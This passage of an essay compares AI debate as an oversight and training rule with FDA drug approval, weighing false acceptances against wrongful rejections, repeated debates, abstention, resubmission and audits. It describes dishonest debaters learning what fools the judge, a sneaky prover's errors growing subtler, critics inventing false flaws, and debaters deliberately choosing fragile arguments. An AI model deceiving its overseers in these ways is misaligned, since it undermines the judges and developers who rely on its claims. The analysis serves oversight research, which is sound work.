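These rates illustrate the method but do not predict how debate would perform. They describe drugs in the 1960s and are the highest estimates for the 1962 rule, and the "doubtful" drugs included some that worked but cost too much.

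Designers who think a false claim winning is far worse than a true one losing would find this rule much too weak, even though it already rejects more than half of the true claims. If L is 20 times B, the rule falls outside all three ranges. These designers would need a rule that better separates true claims from false ones, because making this one stricter would reject still more true claims.

The *VeRA* figures show that better separation of correct and wrong answers makes a rule worth using over a wider range of L relative to B. The debate rejected 21 correct answers and 134 wrong ones, and accepted 37 correct and 3 wrong. It is worth using if L is between 0.16 and 12 times B, compared with 0.25 to 1.2 times B for the single judge. So the debate would be a reasonable rule for most people's views of how bad the two errors are, even though it rejected 36 percent of the correct answers.

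The share of true claims will change during training. If a rule teaches a model to be honest, most of the claims the model submits will be true, and so will most of the claims the rule rejects. With the drug rates and 95 percent true claims, 93 percent of the rejected claims would be true. That figure alone wouldn't justify removing the rule, because the rule may be why the model submits so few false claims, just as the efficacy requirement may have discouraged companies from developing useless drugs. The range of L/B in the table applies only to claims already submitted, so it leaves out this deterrence.

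### Where debate differs from drug approval

A pivotal drug trial costs at least tens of millions of dollars, while the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran cost between a third of a cent and $1.55 each. A debater who loses a true claim could therefore try again many times, and the judge could decide on the overall record. Suppose a true claim wins a debate 44 percent of the time and a false one 19 percent, matching the drug rates. If the judge holds 20 debates on each claim and accepts those that win at least seven, 85 percent of true claims and 7 percent of false ones will pass.

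That calculation assumes that repeated debates on a claim are independent, and for many claims they wouldn't be. In the three *VeRA* runs, the debate rejected 21, 22 and 20 correct answers. These totals are consistent with the same hard answers failing each time, but they don't prove it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Ten AI judges read identical evidence on claims that they could rule supported, refuted or undecided, and 215 of the claims had a definite reference verdict. No judge abstained on 76 of these, but at least seven of the ten abstained on 26. Asking another judge would seldom help with a claim in the second group. In theory, a claim whose every argument is fragile also keeps losing however often the debate is repeated. Repetition would recover true claims that lost by bad luck, and these may be a minority of the true claims rejected.

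Debate also differs from drug testing because a dishonest debater learns what the judge will accept, whereas a useless compound doesn't change to pass a trial. In the prover-verifier experiments, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds and people became worse at spotting them, although Kirchner and colleagues say that this part of their study had design flaws. The verifier also improved, and attackers needed more training to fool it. An estimate that a rule stops 81 percent of false claims would therefore need a date, because the percentage could rise or fall as training continued.

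The critic adapts too, which puts true claims at risk. Friedman thought FDA officials were too cautious because they feared blame, but nobody pays them to defeat a sponsor. A debate critic rewarded for every claim it defeats has a reason to invent flaws. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with the proposer and scored them on whether they were right. The critics still objected to correct solutions in 3 to 11 percent of all code debates, but in less than 2 percent of puzzle debates. The researchers think this is because a critic can easily give a plausible but false account of what a program does, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples. Where false objections are easy to make, a rule that puts the burden on the claimant will reject more true claims.

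The other differences favor debate. A refused drug stays off the market, but a developer can still show a user a refused answer, marked as unproven. Debate researchers can also check a sample of refused claims, whereas a regulator can seldom find out whether a refused drug worked.

### Letting the judge say "not shown"

The simplest change is to stop treating an unproven claim as false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives an example of how a protocol could separate the two. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 50 do. If one of those 50 is mistaken, her conclusion is overturned. Under the protocol, Bob can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive, without finding an error. He can also pick one of her subclaims and continue the debate on it.

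Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is fragile, even if all 50 papers are sound. Fragility means the judge can't rely on her argument, but it isn't evidence that her claim is false. The judge could instead record the claim as not shown and reward neither side.

Under such a rule, the reward would have to be zero whether Alice had answered yes or no. Otherwise, she could still do better by giving the false answer. The reward would also have to be less than she earns for proving a true claim, because a debater with a false claim could otherwise deliberately choose a fragile argument and avoid a loss.

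A judge who can always decline to rule may do so too often. All ten judges in the fact-checking study abstained on some claims that had a definite reference verdict. Some of those abstentions may have been correct, because the judges may have received incomplete evidence. A designer would want to count abstentions on questions with known answers rather than assume they are harmless.

### When a second attempt should count

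Sponsors eventually won approval for most of the refused drugs that they resubmitted. Debaters could also be allowed to resubmit rejected claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Alice needs only one stable way of breaking down her claim, so she might lose with one argument but win with another.

Unlimited attempts, however, would make the rule ineffective. A false claim that passes 19 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. Companies are also tempted to keep retesting useless drugs, but the price of trials deters them, whereas debates are almost free. The judge should therefore count attempts and allow another only if it brings a new argument or new evidence.

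Elasky and colleagues compared debates that stopped after the critic's opening with full debates, in which the claimant spoke again. For four of the five pairs, the later speeches barely changed the verdicts. For the weakest judge, they reduced wrongful rejections from 11.4 to 7.5 percent of all solutions but raised wrongful acceptances from 11.1 to 14.9 percent. The extra speeches in effect loosened that judge's standard, so more true claims and more false ones passed.

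### Provisional acceptance

The FDA's accelerated approvals suggest another option, accepting some claims on weaker evidence and confirming them later. A company could try an AI's suggested code change in a test environment before anyone had proved it correct, since a mistake there does little harm. It could use an unproven answer to a medical question only as a lead for a doctor to check. In both cases L is small, so the threshold for acceptance is low.

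Using an answer and rewarding the model for it are separate decisions, though. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. If they are right, a false claim that does little harm when used can still do a lot of harm when trained on, because the model carries the flawed reasoning over to higher-stakes questions. The developer could immediately use claims that would do little harm if false, and delay the reward until someone has confirmed them.

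They understate the harm of withholding rewards. The 2024 prover trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, probably in part because it got the same flat penalty for any unconvincing solution, whether correct or wrong. Delaying rewards until solutions are confirmed would avoid part of that loss if the confirmations arrived. Confirmation can be slow, though, and many cancer drugs given accelerated approval stayed provisional for years. A provisional answer should therefore expire unless someone confirms it by a set date.

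### Auditing the refusals

Developers could estimate the share of refused claims that are true by checking a random sample. Suppose they check 100 and find that 15 are true. The real share is then probably between 9 and 23 percent. If rejecting a true claim is as bad as accepting a false one, refusal is clearly right, because accepting the claims would be better only if more than 50 percent were true. If rejecting a true claim is six times as bad, that threshold falls to 14 percent, which is within the range, so developers would need a larger sample.

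A labeled sample can also reveal how honest the debaters are. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates, from a small set of cases with known answers, how often an AI judge says yes when it should and when it shouldn't, and uses the two rates to correct its overall results. For the drug rates the relation is:

share of claims accepted = 0.19 + (0.44 − 0.19) × share of claims that are true

If the judge accepts 39 percent of the claims, 80 percent of them are true. The developer can then track this percentage through training without checking every claim, as long as the judge's two error rates haven't changed. Both debaters are learning to influence the judge, so the developer would have to remeasure those rates regularly.

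Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar check before using debate, to find out whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. In their experiments, debate improved overall accuracy, counting correct and wrong solutions equally, only for the three pairs in which the critic was better. In the other two pairs, the judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. An AI model made these assessments and no human checked them, so the large drop is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

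An audit of refusals would miss correct answers that the model stopped giving during training, just as the FDA's files omit drugs that companies abandoned. To find such answers, developers could train one copy of a model in debate and another only for correctness, then ask both the same questions with known answers. If only the second copy gives a correct answer, debate training may have led the first to abandon it. Kirchner and colleagues compared models this way. No drug regulator could have run such a comparison, because the 1962 law applied throughout the United States.

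Both kinds of audit need questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions that people can't answer themselves. If the audit questions are easier, the audit will underestimate how often the rule rejects true claims. Developers could reduce this error by holding debates on questions that will be answered later, such as the result of an experiment in progress, and then checking the rejected claims against the answers.
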